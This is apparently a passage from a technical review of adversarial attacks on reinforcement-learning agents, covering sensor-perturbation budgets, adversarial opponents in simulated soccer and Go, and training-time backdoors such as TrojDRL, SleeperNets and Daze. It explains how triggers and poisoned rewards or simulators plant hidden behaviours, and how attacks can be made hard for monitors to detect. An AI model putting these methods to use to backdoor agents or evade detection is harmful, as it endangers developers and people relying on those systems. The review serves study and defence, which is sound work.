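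None of the bounds guarantees a useful return in practice. The paper corrects the constant that Zhang and colleagues had given for α to 2R_max / (1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, ignoring its sign. With γ = 0.99 the correction is small, from 19,802 to 20,000 times R_max. A discounted return always lies between −100 and +100 times R_max, so an attack can't lower it by more than 200 times R_max even without the bound. The SA bound therefore adds information only if D̄ is below 0.01, meaning that the best attack hardly changes the agent's behaviour. The theory gives a reason to reduce D̄, but how much return that saves has to be measured in experiments.

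### What the budgets mean in physical units

The attacker's usual budget is 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d. Readings are rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how much a reading normally varies. On Hopper, the attacker may therefore falsify each reading by up to 7.5% of its standard deviation. For one of their training algorithms, Zhang and colleagues measured the standard deviations from episodes of an ordinary, undefended policy.

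Converting a budget into degrees or millimetres requires the standard deviation of each sensor's readings, which papers rarely report. The table uses invented values to show the scale.

| Reading | Invented standard deviation | HalfCheetah (0.15) | Hopper (0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.3 radians (17°) | 2.6° | 1.3° | 0.9° |
| Joint speed | 4 radians per second | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
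| Torso height | 5 cm | 7.5 mm | 3.8 mm | 2.5 mm |

For a given ε, the largest change an attacker can make to a reading, in physical units, depends on how the robot moves as well as on its sensors. If an experimenter rescales each policy's observations by their spread in that policy's own episodes, an attacker can falsify the joint angles by twice as many degrees when the policy swings the robot's legs twice as far.

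The attack budgets, which limit how far an attacker can shift each sensor reading, aren't based on measurements of real sensors or attackers. On Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, Zhang and colleagues set the budget, ε, to 1.5, which lets the attacker shift a reading by more than its normal variation.

In Atari tests, the attacker can usually change each pixel's brightness by at most 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is one step in an ordinary 8-bit image, too small for a person to see.

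### Who could carry out such an attack?

Only someone with access to the control software, or to the connection between the sensors and the policy, could rewrite every reading at every step. Zhang and colleagues give such an intruder and ordinary sensor noise as practical cases for their model. In many systems the same intruder could also change the motor commands, which would do more harm with less effort. An intruder would have no reason to stay within the model's limit of 1.3° of joint angle unless a monitor were checking for larger errors, and the model doesn't include one.

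The attacker must also know a great deal. Robust Sarsa and PA-AD need the policy's weights, which an employee or a thief might have, as might anyone if the developer publishes them. SA-RL trains against the victim instead of using its weights. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* trained each SA-RL attacker for 2 million steps. At HalfCheetah's rate of 20 actions per simulated second, a physical robot would have to run under attack for about 28 hours, with the attacker reading its true sensor values and reward throughout. Someone who bought the same robot with the same policy could do this, but a single encounter in a warehouse would not be enough.

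A single ε for all inputs fits few real attackers. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their model with a car that misjudges its position from GPS and drives into a wall. A person who forges GPS signals can move the car's apparent position by many metres but can't alter its wheel-sensor readings. The standard test lets the attacker change both inputs slightly, so it leaves out the large position errors this person could cause and includes wheel-sensor errors they couldn't.

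The false readings don't have to agree with one another. With the invented Hopper values in the table, the attacker can report a joint angle 1.3° too high at one step and 1.3° too low at the next, 8 milliseconds later. The reported angle then jumps by 0.045 radians, which implies an extra speed of 5.6 radians per second, but the attacker can falsify the speed reading by only 0.3. A simple program that compared the change in angle with the reported speed would detect the mismatch. A similar contradiction can arise in Atari when the agent receives four stacked screens, since the attacker may alter the same screen differently each time it appears in the stack.

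Franzmeyer and colleagues studied this weakness in *Illusory Attacks* (2024). They argue that an automated monitor or a person can detect the existing observation attacks, and that detection may set off a security response against the attacker. Their own attacks limit how far the statistics of a whole attacked episode may differ from those of a normal one. These attacks were harder to detect for automated methods and for the people in a small study. This limit is stricter than the standard box in that it rules out jittering joint angles, but looser in that, by itself, it allows an observation far from the truth if the whole sequence looks normal.

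The standard attacker tries to minimize the agent's return, but a real attacker may have a different goal. A thief might want a delivery robot to stop at a certain corner, and a saboteur might want it to fall on someone. Either outcome could lower the robot's return less than running slowly in the wrong direction would. Lin and colleagues' steering attack on Atari is closer to such goals because it leads the agent to a screen the attacker has chosen.

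The model also simplifies the agent. It assumes that the policy stays frozen during the test, which is realistic, since developers often stop training a policy before they deploy it. It also assumes that the agent reacts only to the current observation and has no second sensor and no fallback, such as slowing down or stopping when the readings disagree. A physical robot may have a memory, a second sensor and a fallback. In the three-room example, the attacker tells an agent in room 2 that it is in room 1, and tells it the same thing after it leaves. An agent with a memory could notice the contradiction. Zhang and colleagues suggest studying policies with memory in future work. A policy that fails the test alone might therefore be safe as part of a complete machine. A fallback could also make the machine more vulnerable, because it gives the attacker an easy way to stop the robot.

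### Does a worst case cover weaker attackers?

Critics call attackers with such powers unrealistic. Defenders of the test can answer that a worst case includes all the milder ones. If H is the set of permitted attackers and H′ is a smaller set within it, then

min over h in H of J(π, h) ≤ min over h in H′ of J(π, h)

where J is the agent's expected return. If no attacker in the box can push the return below 2,000, then neither can random noise within the box, an attacker without the weights, or one that keeps its false readings consistent. As logic, this is correct, and it is the best argument for the standard test.

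However, the argument depends on a proved minimum return, and testing against Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD can't prove one. Zhang and colleagues did obtain a proof for Pong. They used convex relaxation to show that, with their defence, no change of up to 1/255 per pixel could alter any action in the episodes they tested, so the return in those episodes was guaranteed. They consider a certified return impossible for most tasks, because it would also require working out how every possible altered action affects the rest of the episode.

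The argument also gives only a minimum score for each policy, which doesn't establish which policy would do better in practice. Suppose policy A never scores below 2,000 under any attack in the box, and policy B can fall to 1,000. Against the attackers that could occur, B might score 3,500 and A only 2,500. An owner who expects sensor noise and occasional vandalism should prefer B, although A wins the standard test. The coin-tossing agent is an extreme case of A, since it is immune to every false observation but earns half of what it could.

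Most importantly, the argument covers only attackers inside the box, which excludes many with far less access. A person who unplugs a sensor changes one reading by a large amount. Someone who delays the signal needs no knowledge of the policy. At a joint speed of 4 radians per second, delaying every reading by a single 8-millisecond step makes the reported angle wrong by 0.032 radians, more than the 0.0225 allowed by the Hopper budget in the table. Attackers who push the robot or change the floor leave the observations accurate, so the model does not cover them.

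Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, study an attacker who can move objects only before the episode starts. They point out that standard observation attacks require real-time access to the agent, whereas anyone who can enter a room can leave something on a table. Their attacker may change only the surroundings, and only into an arrangement that could arise in normal use. The attacker minimises the agent's return subject to a limit on the number of changes, so ε is a number of objects here, not a distance between sensor readings.

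Wang and Liu tested the idea in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup, with one policy controlling both. Each change places an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or puts onions in an empty pot. To choose the changes, they recorded normal episodes and used the policy's gradient to estimate how much each change would lower the probability of the agent's usual actions. They discarded arrangements that the agent had often seen and combined the most damaging of the rest. The attack significantly reduced the return of widely used kinds of agent, even though a stray onion seldom blocks a cook's path. This attacker still needs the policy's weights, but only for planning the changes, and has no contact with the agent once the episode begins.

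The standard defences aren't designed for this attack. SA regularisation, RADIAL and WocaR-RL protect the policy against small changes in every input, but putting an onion on a counter changes a few inputs by a large amount. Ordinary adversarial training can fail too, because an agent that gets no reward in the altered kitchen has nothing to learn from. Wang and Liu therefore first train the agent by imitation to act in altered kitchens roughly as it did in the normal one, then continue with reinforcement learning. They chose a cooking game because the usual benchmarks, including MuJoCo, may not include this kind of interaction with objects. In MuJoCo's Hopper task, for example, the robot is alone on an empty floor, so this attacker would have nothing to move.

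## What do simulated soccer and other contests show about attacks by an opponent?

Gleave and colleagues showed that an opponent can defeat humanoid policies in MuJoCo just by moving its own body in ways those policies handle badly. These policies were clumsy, though, which may be the only reason the attacks worked. Later experiments, including attacks on superhuman Go programs, help settle how far that objection holds.

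### Four contests between simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues used four games that Bansal and colleagues had published in 2018, together with trained players for each.

| Game | Bodies | When the attacker wins | Published victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | two humanoids | the kicker fails to score and the goalkeeper has stayed near the goal | 3 |
| You Shall Not Pass | two humanoids | the runner fails to reach the finish line | 1 |
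| Sumo Humans | two humanoids | the victim falls while the attacker is still standing | 3 |
| Sumo Ants | two four-legged robots | the victim falls while the attacker is still standing | 4 |

The published players had learned by self-play, each practising against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent for between 680 and 1,360 million steps. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, at most 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. An attacker received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

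The victim's policy stayed frozen, so each game was a one-player problem for the attacker. A frozen victim is much easier to beat than one that adapts. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors in *Imitating Opponent to Win*. Against a victim that always plays rock, an attacker soon learns to play paper and wins every game, but it loses every game if the victim switches to scissors.

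In You Shall Not Pass, Gleave and colleagues' adversary won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. The adversary never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeepers in Kick and Defend also win from the ground. In Sumo Humans, where a player that falls loses at once, the adversary kneels in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did.

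### What the masking test proves

Two things could explain the 86%. The adversary might physically obstruct the runner, or the runner's policy might respond badly to the numbers that describe the adversary's body. To find out which, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing its observation of the adversary's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. The adversary was still on the field and moved as before.

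| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The masked runner won 99% of its games. If the adversary had been winning by obstruction, the masked runner would have lost too, and probably more often, because it could not steer around an obstacle. The adversary therefore wins through what the runner observes of it, even though those observations are entirely accurate. An observation attack within a budget has to alter the victim's observations, but this adversary produces harmful ones by lying down. Results in the other games were similar but less clear.

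Masking is a poor defence, because the masked runner wins only 22% of its games against the normal blocker. A runner needs to observe its opponent in order to avoid it, and the adversary exploits that dependence. The test covers only this adversary, and one trained against the masked runner from the start might have found a way to win by obstruction. The simulator also gives the runner the exact position of every joint in its opponent's body. A physical robot would have to estimate those positions from a camera, and the test can't show whether the attack would still work despite errors in those estimates.

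### The number of joints and unfamiliar observations

The adversary had much less success in Sumo Ants than in Sumo Humans. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because the victim observes 24 joint positions of a humanoid opponent but only 15 of an ant, so a humanoid adversary controls more of the victim's input. The result fits their hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because four legs are also steadier than two, and comparing two bodies can't separate the effect of the number of joints from that of the difficulty of staying upright.

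They also looked for the cause inside the victims' networks. They recorded activations during games against a normal opponent, fitted a statistical model to them, and used it to measure how probable the activations were in games against other opponents. The adversary produced the least probable activations, but those produced by an opponent moving at random were only slightly more probable. Yet opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the two Sumo games. Unfamiliar observations are therefore not enough to defeat these victims, and the attacker has to find particular ones.

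### Retraining and a second attack

The obvious defence is to retrain the victim against the adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, where the victim is the runner, this cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its skill against the normal blocker. A runner retrained against both did better, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, about ten percentage points more than before the retraining.

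Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against both retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first adversary had, and they also beat the original runner. Unlike the first, they won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Retraining had apparently removed the runners' confusion and forced the attacker to make contact. This gave the researchers hope that many rounds of retraining might eventually protect a policy.

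### Stronger attackers and a blinded one

The first attack rewarded the attacker only for its own result. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) changed this goal in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*. Bui and colleagues give the new goal as the attacker's expected return minus the victim's. The two goals are equivalent in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. When both players lose a point for a draw, though, the new goal gives the attacker a reason to prefer a draw to a loss, which it lacks if it counts only its own points.

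Bui and colleagues kept this goal and added an imitator, a second network that learns to copy the victim from recorded games. At each step the imitator predicts the victim's next action, and the attacker receives the prediction as an extra input. In the stronger version, the imitator also learns to reduce the attacker's reward.

They then reversed the masking, blinding the trained attackers to the victim by setting their observations of it to zero. Each figure in the table is an attacker's win rate over 1,000 games.

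| Attacker | Kick and Defend | The same, blinded | You Shall Not Pass | The same, blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 28% | 28% | 38% | 1% |
| Method of Gleave and colleagues | 48% | 48% | 56% | 48% |
| The 2021 method | 80% | 80% | 68% | 65% |
| Stronger version of Bui and colleagues | 89% | 89% | 67% | 68% |

In You Shall Not Pass, a normal blocker is almost useless without a view of the runner, but the adversaries hardly need one. Bui and colleagues attribute this to the imitator, which still gives their attackers predictions when the view is removed. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two earlier methods have no imitator and lose only eight and three points without the view. Together with the masking test, this suggests that the adversary mostly performs a routine that works if the runner sees it, whether or not the adversary sees the runner.

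The Kick and Defend figures need more caution because blinding changed none of them, not even the normal goalkeeper's. With 1,000 games per figure, chance alone should move some of them by a point or two, so either the blinding had no effect in this game or the row contains a mistake.

The results for You Shall Not Pass also differ from the original ones. Gleave and colleagues' method wins 56% of games in the later test, compared with 86% in the original. They reported the best of five training runs, which may explain part of the gap. That choice can't explain why the normal blocker wins 38% instead of 47%, because both groups used the only published pair of players for this game. The two tests must have differed in some other way, such as the software version or the rules for ending a game.

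Scoring matters even more in Sumo Ants. The normal opponent wins 39% of games, and the 2021 method wins only 2%. But the 2021 method wins or draws 81%, compared with 56% for the normal opponent. A player can force a draw by jumping to the ground before the players make contact, and the attackers learned to force draws this way. Whether the attack counts as a success therefore depends on how draws are scored.

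### How good is the penalty taker?

Kick and Defend is the most soccer-like of these games and the hardest to interpret. In Gleave and colleagues' tests, goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all won 30% to 50% of penalties. A goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score, and a humanoid whose motors do nothing collapses in front of the goal and stays there. An attacker's win rate should therefore be compared with that baseline.

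The 48% that Bui and colleagues measured for the original method is unimpressive against that baseline. If the kicker would have scored 50% to 70% of its penalties against an idle goalkeeper, the attack removed at most about a quarter of its goals, and possibly none. The later methods are much stronger. At 89%, the attacker removes roughly four-fifths of the goals, whether the kicker would have scored 50% or 70%. These estimates are rough, because the game has three published kickers and the two groups may not have tested the same ones.

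The baseline probably has two causes. Some kickers presumably miss an open goal, and some may be confused by a collapsed goalkeeper because they practised against opponents that stood up. The normal goalkeeper's 28% win rate suggests that some kickers are confused, because if they merely missed, a trained goalkeeper should win at least as often as one lying still, which won 30% to 50% of the time. The comparison is loose, though, because the 28% comes from Bui and colleagues' tests and the 30% to 50% from the original ones.

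Other results also suggest that the published players were far from their best. When Bui and colleagues retrained the kicker against a mixture of their adversary and the normal goalkeeper, its win rate against the normal goalkeeper rose from 71% to 87%. This shows that the original kicker could still improve considerably at ordinary penalties, even after hundreds of millions of training steps. The retrained kicker also won 91% of the time against the adversary, compared with 10% for the original, but we can infer little about future attacks from this because it had practised against that adversary.

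Kick and Defend shows that an opponent can reduce a kicker's success by lying on the ground in the right way, but it is a poor measure of how vulnerable a competent player would be. You Shall Not Pass gives clearer evidence, because an idle blocker almost never wins there and the masking test identifies the cause.

### White-box attackers in Google Research Football

In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) moved the attack to full eleven-a-side matches and asked how much an attacker gains from access to the victim's network. They trained 20 target policies for 50 million steps each, first against a scripted bot and then against another trained policy. Both sides observed a coarse map of the players and the ball.

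A black-box attacker received only this map. Three white-box attackers also received information from inside the target's network at every step:

- the probabilities of the target's possible actions and its estimate of its own future reward,
- the activations of the last layer of its network,
- all of these together.

The action probabilities partly reveal what the target is about to do. Because a situation that is good for the target is bad for the attacker, the attacker can reverse the sign of the target's reward estimate and use it as a first estimate of its own prospects. All three white-box attackers learned faster and ended with better results than the black-box attacker. The two that received activations did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box attacker did after 50 million.

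A rival team would rarely have this access during a match. Casper and colleagues note that developers always have it, so the method helps them find faults before release. The result is less informative about whether soccer policies have strange blind spots, because the attackers trained for as long as the targets and the researchers count any opponent that makes the target fail as adversarial. An attacker could meet that definition by playing better soccer, which the goalkeeper that never stands up clearly doesn't do.

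### PATROL and the limits of its guarantee

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, propose a defence with a proof. It relies on the Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. If V is player 1's expected return in a zero-sum game, then an equilibrium (π₁\*, π₂\*) satisfies

V(π₁, π₂\*) ≤ V(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≤ V(π₁\*, π₂) for all π₁ and π₂

The right-hand part is the guarantee. Whatever policy π₂ an attacker trains, player 1 still gets at least the equilibrium value.

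In a simple coin game, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ. If player 1 chooses heads 70% of the time, an attacker can always choose tails, and player 1's average return is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If player 1 chooses each side half the time, its average return is 0 against every opponent.

The same game shows why repeated retraining can fail. Suppose player 1 always chooses heads. The attacker learns to choose tails, player 1 retrains and chooses tails as well, the attacker switches to heads, and the two go round in circles. Guo and colleagues show that alternating retraining may never settle, even in simple games. PATROL tries to avoid this in four steps:

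1. Keep a small pool of policies for each player, two in the experiments.
2. For each policy, find the opponent in the pool that does it the most damage.
3. Train the policy against that opponent for a while.
4. Repeat, then keep the strongest policy for each player.

In seven small games with known equilibria, PATROL found the equilibrium every time, while self-play and its variants often failed to converge. In the MuJoCo games, Roboschool Pong and StarCraft II, the researchers trained new attackers against the finished policies, using Gleave and colleagues' method and another that rewards the attacker for changing the victim's actions. Attackers won less often against PATROL policies than against self-play ones, although the difference was small in Sumo Ants. On average, the attackers also did no better against a PATROL policy than the opponent trained alongside it did, as expected near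 an equilibrium.

However, the guaranteed return may be low. In You Shall Not Pass, PATROL's first player won 24% of games against its second. If the two were exactly at equilibrium, the guarantee would be that no attacker could push the first player's win rate below 24%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't promise any particular win rate. The proof also shows that the error shrinks as training continues and the number of recorded games grows, but it provides no way to check how close a particular kicker is to equilibrium.

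The experiments can't fill this gap, since a failed attack may only mean that the attacker learned badly. An attacker trained from scratch against a strong victim loses almost every game, so it gets little information about how to improve. PATROL's attackers in Kick and Defend trained for about 30 million steps, which was enough against self-play victims but may not be enough against better ones.

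The guarantee also covers only two players who act at the same time and whose interests are exactly opposed. Guo and colleagues say that it doesn't extend to turn-based games such as Go, and that team games will need new theory. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack through neutral agents, which are on neither side, and argues that PATROL's two-player theory limits its use against such agents. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the assumption that the attacker fully controls the opponent, and offers a provable defence against attackers who may have only partial control.

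### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether adversaries succeed only against weak players by pitting them against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then uses the network to examine possible continuations. Each step of the search is called a visit, and more visits make KataGo stronger.

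The attacker can only place stones or pass, but while planning it can query KataGo's network for its likely move in any position. Wang and colleagues used these outputs to predict KataGo's replies during the attacker's search. Because an attacker that always loses has little to learn from, they trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

The researchers' first attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won through a technicality in the computer scoring rules. KataGo passed when it was clearly ahead, the attacker passed too, and the rules gave the attacker the win because some of its stones were still in KataGo's territory. After the researchers added a rule against passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

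A second attacker, trained against the corrected program, found a more fundamental fault. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Against the corrected program, the attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which makes it far stronger than the best humans. Against the uncorrected program, it still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

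The attacker nevertheless loses to amateurs, while it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This is the best evidence that it exploits a specific fault in KataGo, much as the masking test was in You Shall Not Pass. Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, so the fault is not unique to KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

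The Go results show that these attacks also work against strong players, and in a game that doesn't depend on the fragile balance of a simulated humanoid, which can lose through one small change in its movements. But the Go attack took far more computation. The ring attacker needed about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, while a MuJoCo adversary needed eight hours on four processor cores. The victim's strength seems to have made the attack harder without preventing it.

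### Three defences in Go

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting some of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new version, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the second defence, they alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo for nine rounds. Gleave and colleagues had hoped this kind of repetition might work. The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might misjudge large rings. They trained a new program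 with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

| Defended program | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gives up the ring and exploits a repetition rule | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
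| After nine rounds | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

No defence held against every new attacker. After nine rounds of training, KataGo could beat the attackers it had trained against, but a separately trained one beat it at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program. People find the new rings similar to the old ones and no harder to defend against. KataGo's network had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea. The vision transformer also failed, so the convolutional network cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program trained only against itself may never encounter the positions that would expose the fault.

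The defences did help. The separately trained attacker almost always lost at 4,096 visits, where the original attacker had beaten the unprotected KataGo in 97% of games. Defending against known attacks also took relatively little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as retraining KataGo. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that practice against a much larger and more varied set of attackers might still work, if someone finds a way to produce them with less computation.

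They also suggest updating the victim program while attackers are still learning to beat it, instead of keeping it frozen. A Go server could do this fairly easily. It would be harder to justify for a robot, because further training could introduce new faults after the developers have validated the policy.

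## What do the benchmarks show about tampering with training?

The attackers in Kick and Defend and in Go face a policy that was trained without tampering. A poisoning attacker interferes while the agent is still learning. A developer would discard an agent that played badly, so a backdoor is more dangerous because the agent plays well until the trigger appears. On Atari and MuJoCo, researchers have planted backdoors by altering very few training steps, with little or no loss of return when the trigger is absent. Whether an attacker could do the same to a real developer depends on what the attacker controls.

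### The two scores

The attacker chooses a trigger, written δ, which adds a signal to an ordinary observation, and a target action, a⁺, which the agent should take whenever it receives the signal. The success rate is the probability that it does so:

success rate = average over s of π(a⁺ | δ(s))

The second score compares the poisoned agent's nominal return with that of an agent trained the same way without interference. Researchers call a small difference "stealth" because they assume a developer would notice a backdoor only through a lower return. Neither score measures how much harm the target action does.

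### Fixed rewards in Atari

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted backdoors in agents for six Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Q\*bert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the top left corner of the screen. At a few training steps, they added the patch and replaced the reward with +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 if it took any other. The agent learned from these rewards to take the target action when the patch appeared, just as it learned to play from the game's rewards.

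Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training steps, or 0.025%, was enough to make the agents take the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. Without the patch, they played as well as ordinary agents. In a stronger version of the attack, the attacker also chose the agent's actions at the poisoned steps, but this made little difference in Breakout.

Kiourti and colleagues also tested the patch on an ordinary agent, to check that it was harmless without the backdoor. In Breakout, this agent survived for an average of 723 steps with the patch always on screen and 613 without it. Poisoned agents lost a life after 20 to 26 steps, roughly the time the ball takes to return to the paddle, so an attacker has to keep the patch on screen for a while. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, similarly found that a backdoored agent typically fails only after at least 7 bad steps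 in a row in Atari, and 10 in two-player MuJoCo contests.

### Changing rewards after the episode

A fixed reward can be too small to change the agent's mind. Suppose the attacker pays c for the target action and −c for any other, and let F(a) be the discounted return that follows action a. The agent prefers the target action a⁺ to another action b only if

c + F(a⁺) > −c + F(b), or F(b) − F(a⁺) < 2c

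If an agent earns a reward of 0.1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, its discounted future reward is about 10. An attacker's reward of 1 is then too small to make it take an action that ends the episode. The attacker can raise this reward, c, but then the agent may change its ordinary behaviour to meet the trigger more often. With c = 40 and the trigger in 0.5% of steps, a driving agent that obeys the trigger gains 0.2 on average from each extra step, so driving slowly may increase its total reward. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) uses two small examples to prove that fixed rewards can fail in both ways.

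Their own attack waits until an episode is over. The attacker can then estimate from the record how much return followed each step, and adjust the rewards so that this future no longer influences the choice. In the idealised version, the agent's value in a triggered state is

V(δ(s)) = π(a⁺ | δ(s))

so the agent does best by always obeying. Its value in ordinary states doesn't change, so the best policy there is the same as before.

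The table compares this attack with the version of TrojDRL that does not change the agent's actions. It gives each return as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's return, capped at 100%.

| Task | Most steps poisoned | Success, fixed rewards | Return, fixed rewards | Success, SleeperNets | Return, SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Q\*bert | 0.03% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
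| Car Racing | 0.5% | 73.0% | 26.6% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 57.2% | 91.4% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Safety Car (simulated robot) | 0.5% | 86.7% | 81.3% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the two Atari games, fixed rewards do almost as well, so testing only on those games would not have revealed the weakness that the theory predicts. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea added the other four tasks because they found Atari so easy to poison.

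The SleeperNets figures come from the best of several settings. In Car Racing, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100% across settings, so an attacker would probably need to practice on a similar task first. The returns are also uncertain because each is an average over only three training runs. In Safety Car the standard deviation was 25 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a 10% drop in return.

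The trading task shows why an attack's success differs from the harm it does. The data came from a period when the price of bitcoin rose steeply, and the target action was to bet everything on a fall. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea suggest that the backdoor was easy to plant because the agent could reverse the bet the next day and so risked only one day's price change.

### A simulator that never touches the reward

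A physics engine such as MuJoCo receives torques and returns the next state, while the developer's own code often computes the reward. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the maker of such a simulator could plant a backdoor without reading or changing any reward. Their attack, Daze, instead changes the consequences of the agent's actions.

The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to an observation. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulation continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for a few steps. Random torques are likely to make a hopping robot stumble, which lowers its return even though the reward code is unchanged.

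The method works only if random actions do worse than deliberate ones, as they do in almost any task worth training for. Under a formal version of this condition, Rathbun and colleagues prove that every optimal policy in the tampered simulator takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears and is also optimal in the untampered simulator. Training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, so they also tested agents trained with PPO, averaging the results over five training runs per task.

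| Task | Steps with the trigger | Steps with random actions | Success | Nominal return, poisoned | Nominal return, unpoisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1% | 2.0% | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 1% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 1% | 0.19% | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 0.12% | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 0.23% | 99.9% | 480 | 380 |
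| Pacman | 0.3% | 0.18% | 99.4% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout | 0.3% | 0.19% | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |

In the MuJoCo tasks, the target action set every motor to −1, and an attempt counted as a success if each command came within 0.2 of that. Rathbun and colleagues report no drop in return on these tasks, although HalfCheetah's return fell by 6%, which is only about one standard deviation.

Daze also succeeded 99.5% of the time against HalfCheetah agents trained with another algorithm, TD3, without lowering their return. These agents earned about eight times the return of the PPO agents, whose weakness might have made them easy to corrupt. The TD3 comparison for Hopper is less useful because its unpoisoned return and standard deviation are identical to the PPO figures, which suggests a copying mistake.

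Daze also beat both reward-changing attacks on MuJoCo by a wide margin. The fixed-reward attack succeeded 20% to 66% of the time, and SleeperNets less than 8%. This doesn't prove that changing rewards is a poor way to attack robots, because both methods were designed for discrete actions and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous torques. They say better adaptations may be needed.

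### An opponent's behaviour as the trigger

In two-player contests, an attacker can trigger the backdoor through its own actions. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) used four MuJoCo contests, with standing still for a few steps as the trigger. They trained one policy to win and another to lose as fast as possible. They then trained a third network, the victim, to imitate the first policy in ordinary games and the second after the trigger. The victim has a memory, which lets it keep losing after its opponent starts moving again.

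| Contest | Victim's result after the trigger (win / tie / loss) | Without the trigger | Two ordinary players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 24% / 2% / 74% | 50% / 5% / 45% | 51% / 3% / 46% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 10% / 69% / 21% | 47% / 1% / 52% | 47% / 1% / 51% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17% / 0% / 83% | 50% / 0% / 50% | 50% / 0% / 51% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 11% / 55% / 34% | 28% / 42% / 30% | 36% / 34% / 30% |

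The trigger lowers the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points, but the attacker doesn't always win as a result. When humanoids run to a goal, the victim loses less often after the trigger than before, because most games end in a tie. The paper's statement that losses rise by 4% to 33% is therefore wrong for this contest. In Sumo, the backdoor also weakens the victim in ordinary games, where it wins 28% of the time, compared with 36% for a player without the backdoor.

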